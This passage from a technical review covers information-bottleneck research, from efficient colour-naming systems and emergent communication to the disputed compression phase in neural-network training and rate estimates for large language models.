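- With learning alone, they were too simple, and about 6% collapsed into a single word for every colour.
- With communication alone, they tended to be more complex, and the most complex went well beyond any language in the survey.

The combined process also made vocabularies more like human ones. When it started from artificial systems that were efficient but unlike human languages, the average dissimilarity to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. Most runs with three colour terms ended near the systems people use, and a minority ended near the optimal one. Real three-term languages may therefore use a good solution that is easier to reach than the best one.

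The two sets of simulations gave different results for communication alone. In one, vocabularies stayed within about the human range, while in the other some went well beyond it. The games differed in the precision they required, since choosing between two chips takes less than picking one out of 330. Vocabularies stay close to the bound despite such changes, but their position along it depends on the set-up.

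### Informing a listener and serving a task

In all these models, a word is good if it lets the listener recover the colour, whatever the listener will do with it. But people also talk to get things done. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes informativeness (how well the listener can recover the speaker's meaning) from usefulness (how well the listener then performs a particular task).

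They illustrate the difference with a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver about the angle of the steering wheel. The driver needs to keep the wheel within a narrow range around straight ahead. Suppose that all angles are equally likely and that the acceptable range covers a tenth of the circle.

| What the two words distinguish | Information about the angle (bits) | Information about whether the angle is acceptable (bits) |
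|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or not | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Two halves, with straight ahead in the middle of one | 1 | 0.108 |
| Two halves, with straight ahead on the boundary | 1 | 0 |

The most informative vocabularies divide the circle in half, and one of them is useless for this task. The most useful vocabulary conveys less about the angle, and it conveys even less as the acceptable range narrows. If that range were a hundredth of the circle, the vocabulary would convey only 0.08 bits. It would also be a poor vocabulary for a driver who next had to turn left, while the halves in the last row would be ideal. In the information bottleneck, the two goals are different choices of Y.

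Tucker and colleagues trained networks on a weighted sum of three terms: a reward for success in the task, a penalty for divergence between the speaker's belief and the listener's reconstruction of it, and a penalty on the rate of the words. In a colour game, they held the first two weights equal and gradually raised the third. The resulting vocabularies covered the human range of complexity and lay close to the bound. Their dissimilarity to human languages averaged 0.151, compared with 0.18 for the optimal bottleneck languages and around 0.4 for two kinds of network trained only for usefulness.

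This does not show that usefulness shaped human colour words. The advantage over the bottleneck optimum is small, and the networks trained for usefulness alone could vary in complexity only through the number of words they were given. The colour game also separates usefulness from informativeness poorly, since success requires little more than knowing the colour. A second experiment, with 25,000 photographs, separates them better. Adding the reward for informativeness helped pairs of networks communicate about types of image they had never seen in training. A vocabulary that describes the world more generally is more complex than one built for a single task, but it is more useful for new tasks.

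Colour words can also be judged by how well they help identify objects. Tan and colleagues took X to be the average colour of an object in a photograph and Y to be the kind of object, such as an apple or a banana. They derived some recognisable colour classes this way, though they also discuss the method's shortcomings.

### Need, low complexity and learning

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the distribution of need under which its words would convey the most information about the chips, and averaged these distributions over all languages. This gives extra weight to the colours that languages already name precisely, which makes the languages look more efficient. Testing on languages left out of the estimate does not fully solve the problem, since languages name colours in similar ways. However, Chaabouni and colleagues treated every chip as equally common and still found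 that human languages were near the bound.

Independent evidence about need is harder to interpret. *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues, 2017) argues that languages name warm colours more precisely than cool ones because people talk more about warm-coloured objects. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) shows that artificial vocabularies built only from distances in CIELAB also name warm colours more precisely, so the shape of colour space could explain the difference. The second paper also tested the prediction that, if a vocabulary conveys as much as it can, halving the need for a colour should lower the precision of naming it by one bit. Need estimated from how often colours appear on foreground objects in photographs fitted this prediction fairly well (correlation 0.83),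 but need inferred from the artificial vocabularies did not (0.32). The calculation of precision itself uses need, which builds in part of the correlation for both estimates.

Communities may also differ in how often they need to refer to each colour. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues inferred this need separately for 130 languages and found that it was 30 times as high for some regions of colour space as for others. The regions of highest need matched the colours of salient objects such as ripe fruit. Allowing need to vary between languages improved predictions of their colour vocabularies.

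Human languages cluster near the simple end of the bound, at values of β between 1 and about 1.14. The bottleneck does not predict this, since all points on the curve are equally optimal. Zaslavsky and colleagues note that languages occupy the steepest part of the curve, where each extra bit of rate adds the most relevant information. This does not explain why languages stop there, because the curve is always steepest at its start and its slope at any point is 1/β. At a β of 1.14, another bit of rate would still add about 0.88 bits of information about colour. Something outside the model must keep vocabularies small, and the simulations suggest that learning and discrete signals are candidates.

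The clustering also makes efficiency easier to achieve. A language with one word for all colours lies exactly on the bound. An average shortfall of 0.18 bits is small compared with a rate of 2.65 bits, but it is about a fifth of a rate of 0.84 bits.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, treat ease of learning and efficient communication as two leading explanations for what word meanings have in common across languages. In earlier work, they found that neural networks learn colour categories more easily when the categories are convex, meaning that any colour between two members of a category also belongs to it. If people prefer categories that are easy to learn, efficient communication might be a side effect.

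Carlsson and colleagues tested artificial languages that divide colour chips into vertical stripes by hue and ignore lightness. The stripes were slightly more convex than human colour categories, and a neural network generalised them from examples just as well, but they were not especially efficient. Convexity and easy learning therefore do not guarantee efficiency, at least when a single network learns a language once.

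In *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) defend a different version of the learning account. They treat language learning as compressing experience into hypotheses about which things belong together. If these hypotheses have the same structure as the meanings speakers want to convey, learning and communication are mathematically the same problem, and a learner who never talks to anyone will still pass through efficient vocabularies. Their simulated learner of colour words fitted this account. It is therefore hard to tell from colour words whether learning or communication made languages efficient. Number words may be a better test, because people have one mental system for approximate quantities and another for keeping track of a few objects. If children learn number words with the second system while the meanings adults convey rest on the first,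 learning alone should lead away from efficient vocabularies.

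## Training experiments on small neural networks

The networks that invented colour words compressed their messages even though their training did not penalise long ones. An older and more ambitious proposal is that neural networks do something similar whenever they learn to label things, and that this explains generalisation, their success on examples they have never seen.

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of labelled examples. One pass through those examples is called an epoch.

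Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so by the data-processing inequality it can't contain more information about the input X or the label Y than the previous layer does. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, therefore proposed treating each layer as a representation Z. Researchers can plot its rate I(X;Z) and relevant information I(Z;Y) on a graph called the information plane and compare the layer with the information bottleneck bound.

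Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that compression is necessary for generalisation. Because a network sees only n examples, it can appear to have more relevant information than it really has. The possible excess grows in proportion to K/√n, where K, the effective number of distinct representations, is about 2 to the power of the rate. Each extra bit of rate therefore doubles the possible excess, and offsetting this takes four times as many examples. This limit applies to the worst case, so a network with a high rate loses the guarantee but may still generalise well. They also saw no reason to believe that the training methods of the time would reach the optimum.

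### Two phases of training

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) provided the first experimental evidence. The inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely. A rule with a little randomness assigned each string one of two labels, so that the input carried about 0.99 bits of information on the label. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1.

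To estimate information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. A layer of three units has 27,000 possible readings. The network always responds to the same pattern in the same way, so the estimated rate is the entropy of these readings. It is 12 bits if every pattern produces a different reading, and 1 bit if the patterns split evenly between two readings.

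Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and plotted every layer on the information plane. For a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, they lost information about the input. By the end, the layers lay close to the information bottleneck bound, each at its own value of β. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely why the networks did not overfit, meaning that they did not learn chance features of their training examples.

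Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also proposed a mechanism by which training makes a network discard information about its input. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches produced similar adjustments. After about 350 epochs, the errors were small and the adjustments varied almost at random from batch to batch. They argued that this randomness drives a network towards states that keep as little information about the input as a low error allows.

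One of their results complicates the claim that compression helps. When they trained networks on only 5% of the input patterns, the compression phase removed much of the information about the label, which they compared to overfitting. They also acknowledged the need to test their findings on larger problems.

### The effect of the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper) and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used activation function that outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, showed the same difference between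 tanh and ReLU under a different method of estimating information.

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a one-unit model. The unit multiplies a Gaussian input of variance 1 by a weight and applies the activation function, and the experimenter then bins the output. For bins 1/15 wide, which makes 30 bins for tanh, the calculation gives these values.

| Weight | Binned information with tanh (bits) | Binned information with ReLU (bits) |
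|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

Weights usually start small and grow during training. With tanh, this growth first spreads the outputs over more bins and then piles them up in the two outermost ones, so the estimate of the information they carry about the input rises and then falls. The rise and fall could appear even in a network that learned nothing useful, as long as its weights grew. With ReLU, half of the outputs are always zero, and the rest spread out without limit instead of piling up in the outermost bins.

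They also found that compression and generalisation can occur without each other. In linear networks, whose units apply no nonlinear function, mutual information can be calculated exactly if one assumes a fixed amount of noise in the layer. None of these networks compressed in the basic setting, although some generalised well and others overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed substantially but still overfitted somewhat.

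Saxe and colleagues found evidence against the proposed mechanism, in which randomness in the weight adjustments causes compression. When they trained tanh networks on all the examples at once, which removes this randomness, the networks compressed just as much. The change from consistent to erratic adjustments also occurred in networks that did not compress.

Another experiment bears more directly on whether goals shape representations. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the correct answer and 70 were irrelevant. The network's total information about the input, I(X;Z), showed no compression. But its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones grew. The network was discarding information its task did not need while it was still fitting the data. Measuring only I(X;Z) can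 therefore miss the kind of compression that matters most here.

### Infinite information and clustering

Binning was necessary because a layer's rate, the quantity researchers wanted to measure, has no useful value in an ordinary network. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained the problem in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* for networks with activation functions that always increase, such as tanh. Two different inputs almost always produce different outputs, so in principle the exact output identifies the input, even if the outputs differ only in the tenth decimal place. If the input varies continuously, the rate of every layer is infinite. If it takes one of 4,096 equally likely values, the rate of every layer is exactly 12 bits before, during and after training.

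The falling curves therefore could not be evidence of lost information. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves for the 2017 network flattened towards the constant 12 bits. The rate is meaningful only if something in the network discards information, so they added noise, a small random number, to every hidden unit's output during both training and use. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left the number of errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

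In noisy networks the rate is finite, and it sometimes fell during training. A single tanh unit that receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to separate 3 from the others shows why. As its weight grows, the four outputs first move apart, and then the three that share a label move close together at one end of the tanh curve until the noise makes them indistinguishable. If the four inputs are equally common, the rate falls from nearly 2 bits to about 0.81 bits, which is the information needed to identify the label. This kind of compression is clustering, in which the network moves inputs of the same class close together.

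Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned estimates had been measuring this clustering. The claim that training simplifies representations therefore still holds in a geometric sense. They also corrected Saxe and colleagues by showing that a small network could cluster its inputs and compress even with an activation function that never flattens out, in this case a relative of ReLU.

Clustering did not explain generalisation either. The noisy version of the 2017 network did compress, and it labelled 97% of new patterns correctly, but its loss on new patterns began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, as in overfitting. A version with restricted weights hardly compressed at all, yet it reached 98% and showed no such rise. One pair of networks on a small artificial task can't settle how compression relates to generalisation, but it is enough to refute the claim that compression is necessary.

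Binning also fails for larger networks. In a network trained on MNIST, each of the 10,000 test images produced a different pattern of binned activations even with only two bins per unit, so the information estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training. But the distances between representations showed that the last two layers had clustered images of the same digit.

### Labels that the input determines

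The bottleneck has a separate difficulty with ordinary labelling tasks, regardless of how information is estimated. In most of these tasks, each input X has one correct label Y, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that the bound then consists of two straight lines. Relevant information rises by one bit per bit of rate until it reaches H(Y), the entropy of the labels, then stays constant.

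For ten equally common digits, the corner between these lines lies at log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. One system might name the digit correctly for a random half of the inputs and leave a blank for the rest. Its rate and its relevant information are both 1.66 bits, so it lies exactly on the bound. A system with the same rate that sorts the digits into groups of similar shapes also lies on the bound. Being on the bound therefore doesn't show that a representation is an interesting summary of its input.

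Because the lines are straight, the usual way of exploring the trade-off doesn't work either. Minimising I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) gives the corner for every β above 1 and no representation at all for every β below 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues recovered the points in between by penalising the square of the rate. Networks trained on MNIST with this penalty grouped the digits into ten, six, three or one clusters as the penalty increased. One network with three clusters gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits together, while other runs with the same penalty produced different groupings. All such groupings score nearly the same on mutual information, so the objective doesn't favour a sensible one.

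Kolchinsky and colleagues also dispute Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's suggestion that later layers give up relevant information in exchange for a lower rate. If a network makes no errors on its training examples, every layer must hold all the information about those labels, so later layers can have a lower rate than earlier ones but no less relevant information. The proofs do not strictly apply to the 2017 task, because its labels were slightly random. But the input determined about 0.99 of a possible 1 bit of the label, and Kolchinsky and colleagues show that their results hold approximately for nearly deterministic tasks like this one.

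### The defence, and the dispute in 2025 and 2026

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of this criticism. In a section on noise in their 2017 paper, they pointed out that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple labelling rule from a very complicated one if the rule is deterministic. They therefore treated the rule as slightly random near the boundary between labels, and read a network's final outputs as probabilities. A defender can likewise treat the bins as a way to ignore tiny differences, such as those in the tenth decimal place. This gives a reasonable measure of how robust a representation is, but Saxe and colleagues reply that the network does not use the bins when it operates, and that nobody had shown that this robustness affects generalisation.

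In a tutorial that September, Tishby (2018) still listed the convergence of layers to the bound among the main results. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), included a later manuscript on compression and generalisation. By then, neither the manuscript nor the 2017 paper, which spells Shwartz-Ziv's name differently, had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

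Other researchers found compression under conditions that the critics had not tested. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Gabrié and colleagues in which ReLU networks compressed when the task contained irrelevant information, and a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network. The 2019 result is consistent with the experiment with 70 irrelevant inputs. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the bottleneck in terms of synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have together, and reports clear compression phases where the standard version shows none. Compression phases in this new quantity do not support the original claim about I(X;Z), and their link to generalisation needs separate evidence.

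*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) is the most careful recent test. Each unit in the layers they measured outputs only 0 or 1, so the rate is finite and equals the entropy of the layer's patterns. They also checked how many examples it takes to estimate this entropy. Ten units have 1,024 possible patterns, which 10,000 examples can cover, but 20 units have over a million. The estimated entropy of such a layer tends to level off at the logarithm of the number of examples, whatever the network is doing. Some earlier studies of binary networks measured layers of that size.

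Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four data sets for 3,000 epochs each, and measured mainly layers of ten or fewer units. In most networks, the rate ended at least 25% below its peak, so compression is common even when the measurement is sound. In one network trained on MNIST, the rate of the last hidden layer ended just above 3.32 bits, as one would expect if the layer had settled on about one pattern per digit. But in the networks they show in detail, the rate was highest in the first epoch, without the initial rise that the two-phase account describes.

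They then compared the final rate with accuracy on new examples, across networks that differed in their starting weights and in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows the number of layers in which they found a statistically significant relationship.

| Data set | Lower rate went with lower accuracy | Lower rate went with higher accuracy | No clear relationship |
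|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 task | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST digits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Images of clothing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Small colour photographs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the four layers for the 2017 task were too wide for a reliable estimate. Part of the explanation is that a network can lower its rate by discarding what the task needs. Strong weight decay can cause this, lowering rate and accuracy together. Nothnagel and Geiger add that this does not explain every case, since stronger weight decay raised the rate in some networks. Their networks were also very small, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate these quantities for networks of current size.

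Researchers who use the theory still disagree about its account of training. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) accepts the compression phase as an empirical regularity and compares its timing with that of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after fitting its training examples. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) uses the bottleneck as a theoretical tool but does not treat its account of training as settled. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to the difficulty of estimating mutual information, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that finite values on an information plane generally depend on an added modelling choice. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea to language models.

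The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training often makes a network represent inputs with the same label more similarly, and that it can suppress inputs irrelevant to the task. Controlled experiments have contradicted each of the stronger claims that this happens in a separate later phase, that random adjustments cause it, and that it explains generalisation.

### Networks made to compress

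Instead of waiting for compression to happen, an experimenter can put it in the training objective. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, found a practical way to do this. The obstacle is that computing I(X;Z) requires p(z), the overall frequency of each representation, and computing I(Z;Y) requires p(y|z), the correct forecast from each representation. Neither is available for a large network, so the method replaces them with approximations, r(z) and q(y|z). *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes the resulting loss, in the present notation, as the average over training examples of

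D_KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] − β log q(y|z).

The first term is never smaller than the true rate on average, because coding representations with the wrong frequencies can only add bits. Apart from the weight β and a constant, the second term never exceeds the relevant information, because a wrong forecast can only score worse than the right one. Training therefore minimises an upper limit on the true bottleneck expression. If the approximations are poor, the limit is loose and the network may learn a representation some way from the information bottleneck bound.

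In the usual version, the network does not output a fixed code for an input. For each coordinate it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the code at random from that bell curve. The approximation r(z) is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the cost of a coordinate a simple formula:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / ln 2 bits.

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 ignores the input and adds nothing to the penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds 5.5 bits. The penalty rises when the network moves a code away from the centre or makes it more precise, so the network learns to do either only if the forecast improves enough. Building the randomness into the network avoids the infinite-information problem.

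Wu and colleagues also used this form of network to find the thresholds of β below which a network learns nothing. Alemi and colleagues multiply the rate by β, instead of the relevant information, so in their convention a larger β means more compression. Kolchinsky and colleagues list the work of Alemi and colleagues among the papers suggesting that controlled compression can protect a network against adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered slightly to cause a mistake. A later variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, penalises only the information about the input that the label does not account for. According to *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), it compared favourably with the original method, possibly because it does not force r(z) to be a standard bell curve.

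A benefit from adding a compression penalty is weak evidence of how networks behave without one. In the MNIST experiment by Kolchinsky and colleagues, a network with noise but no compression penalty reached almost perfect accuracy on its training examples while keeping information about each image that was irrelevant to the digit. With even a small penalty, the network's representations of each digit shrank to a compact cluster.

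### Generative models with limited capacity

A network trained with the same kind of loss to reconstruct its input, instead of predicting a label, is a variational autoencoder. Bates and Jacobs trained this type of network on pictures of potted plants. It is also a generative model, which can create new examples by decoding a randomly drawn code. The weight on the rate sets the network's capacity.

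Rate-distortion theory predicts how such a model should distort the world. If a Gaussian feature is encoded with b bits, the average reconstruction is 1 − 1/4^b times as far from the feature's mean as the original. For the four equally variable features with error weights of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, the optimal code therefore shrinks a one-unit difference between two inputs as follows.

| Capacity | Weight 16 | Weight 4 | Weight 1 | Weight 0.25 |
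|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

At 3 bits, the model gives the same representation to inputs that differ only in the last two features. At 10 bits, its representation is nearly faithful. In the optimal code, a feature's variance has the same effect as its weight in the task, so the training data can distort the representation in the same way the task can.

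Bates and Jacobs's results agree with part of this prediction, since every reconstruction approached the average picture at very low capacity. But the prediction is for the optimal code, and a trained network can do worse if r(z) is a poor approximation or training stops at an inferior solution. The prediction also assumes a penalty on capacity. Without one, a network can keep the last two features without increasing its loss.

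## Measurements on large language models

During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a large language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The forecasting task that the bottleneck solves exactly uses the same loss, so the natural relevance variable Y for a language model is the text that follows. Y includes more than the next token because the representation at one position also feeds into the predictions at later positions, and training adjusts it to help with all of them.

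This objective is broad, since almost anything about the world can help to predict text. Keeping track of the pieces helps a network continue a chess commentary, and keeping track of who owes what helps it continue a contract. But some information improves prediction much more than other information. Suppose a rule of grammar saves 0.1 bits on every token, while an obscure fact raises the probability of the right word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, but only once in every billion tokens. The fact saves about 9 bits each time, or 0.000000009 bits per token on average, so the rule saves about 11 million times as much. Both are relevant, and a network with enough capacity would keep both. In 4 trillion tokens of training text, the fact would come up about 4,000 times.

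A language model's training loss rewards relevant information but does not penalize rate, the amount of information the model keeps about its input. If the model compresses its input, the pressure to do so must come from something else, such as the size of the network or the training procedure.

### Estimating the rate of a large model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues estimated rate and relevant information for dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in *Learning is Forgetting*. Sorting each unit's output into bins, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, would take far too much memory for a model with 5,120 units in each of 64 layers. They used a cheaper method from Conklin's earlier work, the soft-entropy estimator:

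1. Run the model on 10,000 passages of web text and record the vector (the list of unit outputs) at every position in every layer.
2. Scale each vector to length 1, which keeps only its direction.
3. Choose 100 reference directions at random and measure how closely each vector points along each of them.
4. Convert these 100 measurements into shares that add up to 1, giving larger shares to closer directions.
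5. Average the shares over all positions in a layer and calculate the entropy of the average.
6. Repeat step 5 separately for the positions of each token, and average the resulting entropies, weighting each token by how common it is.

The entropy from step 5 minus the average from step 6 estimates I(X;Z) for that layer, and the researchers average these estimates over layers. Grouping positions by the next token instead of the current one gives I(Z;Y).

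Suppose there are only four reference directions and two equally common words. Vectors for one word have average shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and those for the other have 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The overall average is 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.72 bits. The entropy for each word alone is 1.36 bits, so the estimated rate is 0.37 bits. If each word always produced its own distinct vector, the exact vector would identify the word and carry the full 1 bit. The estimate is lower because the method blurs nearby directions together.

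The blurring affects how every result in the paper should be interpreted. With 100 reference directions, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, however much information the vectors hold. The highest single-token rate in any model was about 0.15 of this maximum, or 1 bit, although web text contains tens of thousands of different tokens. The estimator therefore measures how far apart the model places different tokens relative to a coarse set of directions, much as binning measured clustering in small networks. Using 50 reference directions changed the values slightly but left the overall pattern the same.

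Most long passages of text occur only once, so nobody can calculate an average vector for "everything that followed this exact paragraph". The researchers therefore used a version of back-off, an old language-modelling technique that replaces the full context with a short one. They grouped positions by the current token alone, then by the last two, three or four tokens, and used the same number of following tokens for Y. They considered the estimates reliable for up to three tokens, because those values had begun to settle after about 5,000 passages.

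### Expansion and compression during training

OLMo2 is a family of open models whose developers also released checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. In the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), relevant information rose early in training. The model's rate then fell, and the model moved towards the bound as its loss levelled off. The 32-billion version behaved similarly. The 1-billion version completed the early rise but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound.

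When the researchers grouped by single tokens, the later phase lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate while preserving relevant information, as Tishby's account of training predicts. For sequences of three or four tokens, both the rate and the relevant information fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because the text before a position and the text after it come from the same source, so it is hard to compress one without the other.

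They also suggest that a model needs a minimum size to compress data of a given complexity. Two other families fit this idea only with additional explanations. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens of training text, behaved much like the small OLMo2 model. But a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters did compress, while one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models had seen only about 300 billion tokens. The researchers argue that this was little enough text for the smaller model to compress, but too little to finish training the larger one. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

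The two phases are fairly well supported. They appeared in the 7-billion-parameter model on web text, post-training examples and exam questions. They are more surprising here than in the small networks because language models often see each passage only once, while the small networks entered the second phase only after hundreds of passes through the same examples. However, the estimator blurs directions, so in the second phase the model may be bringing related tokens closer together without losing any information that its later layers could use.

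### A bound that is too generous

The researchers could compute the information bottleneck bound only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, because their calculation failed to converge for larger ones. For the models, they used the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) instead. By the data-processing inequality, no representation can lie above this line, so the bound lies on or below it. A model whose true information values were close to the line would therefore be close to the bound.

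The line is less useful for ranking models. Conklin and colleagues measure "optimality" by the ratio of relevant information to rate, which is 1 on the line. In the example of the four skies and the chance of rain, the best code at 0.33 bits has a ratio of 0.36 and the best code at 2 bits has a ratio of 0.16, though both are optimal. A model with a lower rate may thus score higher without wasting less. Points near the origin are also always close to the line, because a model with a rate of 0.15 can be at most 0.15 from it.

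The method may also partly explain why the results move towards the line for longer sequences. If every three-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each group would contain a single vector, whether the researchers grouped by the preceding or the following text. The two estimates would then be identical, and the ratio would be 1 even for an untrained model. Real samples contain many repeated sequences, so this can't account for the whole result, but the effect grows with sequence length. The problem is clearest at four tokens, where some estimates crossed the line, which the true values cannot do. The comparison of OLMo2 models of different sizes uses three-token sequences.

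Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their line is looser than the true bound and that their estimates are relative to a particular sample of text. They can still compare models because they use the same sample for each. Their evidence supports the claim that large models end up with similar ratios of relevant information to rate, but it does not establish that the models have found "an optimal compression" of their training text.

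### Benchmark scores and post-training

For the most practical finding, the researchers compared information estimates for 47 models from six families with each model's average score on six benchmarks. The benchmarks test skills such as graduate-level science, competition mathematics and following instructions. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

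| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Rate (single tokens) | −0.38 |
| Relevant information (single tokens) | 0.08 |
| Ratio of relevant information to rate | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The figure for relevant information is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so models that keep more information about the next token are not detectably better on the benchmarks. Models that keep less information about the current token do tend to be better. Better models also devoted a larger share of their representations to distinctions between contexts and a smaller share to distinctions between single tokens.

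Preference information is estimated from a different data set, in which each prompt has one reply that raters preferred and one that they rejected. The researchers grouped the model's vectors by this label and estimated how much information they carried about it. The relevance variable is human approval, or at least whatever distinguishes the two sets of replies. The preferred replies were often more relevant or more correct, which may explain why preference information also predicts scores in mathematics and science.

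On individual benchmarks, the ratio predicted performance on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not on following precise instructions, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information did predict instruction-following, with a correlation of 0.39.

These correlations do not show that better compression causes better performance. A developer with more money and better data may produce a model that both scores higher on the benchmarks and has a higher ratio. Conklin and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, but not for data quality or training methods. The 47 models are also not independent, since models in the same family share much of their design. A direct test would change a model's compression while keeping its data and size the same. The researchers propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training, but have not tried it.

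After pre-training, developers usually post-train a model on examples of good answers and on human preferences. This changes the training objective, so the bottleneck predicts that the representation should change too. Post-trained Llama models consistently had more preference information than their pre-trained counterparts, but in the Gemma family the increase was consistent only for the latest version, Gemma 3. Post-training changed the rate very little in either family. Conklin and colleagues conclude that pre-training determines the broad compression and post-training changes what information the representation contains.

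That is a reasonable reading, but a preference label takes at most one bit to store, and a vector with thousands of coordinates can easily hold it. The model can therefore add what the new objective requires without losing much of what it learned before. The paper does not test how far post-training removes information that the new objective does not need.

### Noun categories in people and models

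Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with people's judgements about nouns. The human data come from three classic psychology studies, published between 1973 and 1978, that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People in these studies rated how typical each item is of its category, and they rated a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a penguin.

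For each model, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the nouns by their vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared these groups with the human categories using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. At its best layer, the typical model scored about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. These figures call for caution because the paper gives an average of about 0.45 for vectors at the input layer, but a table in its appendix lists values between −0.02 and 0.29 for the same layer.

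Models did much worse on differences within a category. The researchers measured how closely the vector for an item, such as "robin", pointed in the same direction as the vector for its category, "bird", and compared this with the typicality ratings. For most models that generate text, the rank correlation was below 0.2. Older methods that assign one fixed vector to each word did better. Word2Vec, from 2013, had correlations between 0.35 and 0.44. The text network of CLIP, which learned to match captions with images, reached 0.53 on the smallest data set and about 0.3 on the others.

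Shani and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to training objectives, and the information bottleneck offers a possible explanation. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. For CLIP's text network, the relevance variable is the picture that goes with a caption, so how much a bird looks like a typical bird probably matters. A generative model needs a vector that helps it continue the text after "robin", and how typical robins are of birds may matter little for that. However, a low correlation does not show that a model has lost information about typicality, because that information could be in a part of the vector that the comparison with "bird" does not pick out. The study also did not ask the models which birds were more typical.

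The paper's main claim is that models compress more efficiently than people do but preserve less meaning. The researchers had no external relevance variable, so they scored each set of groups by adding two quantities: the information a group gives about which item it contains, and the average squared distance between the items' vectors and the centre of their group. Lower scores are better, and every model's groups scored lower than the human categories.

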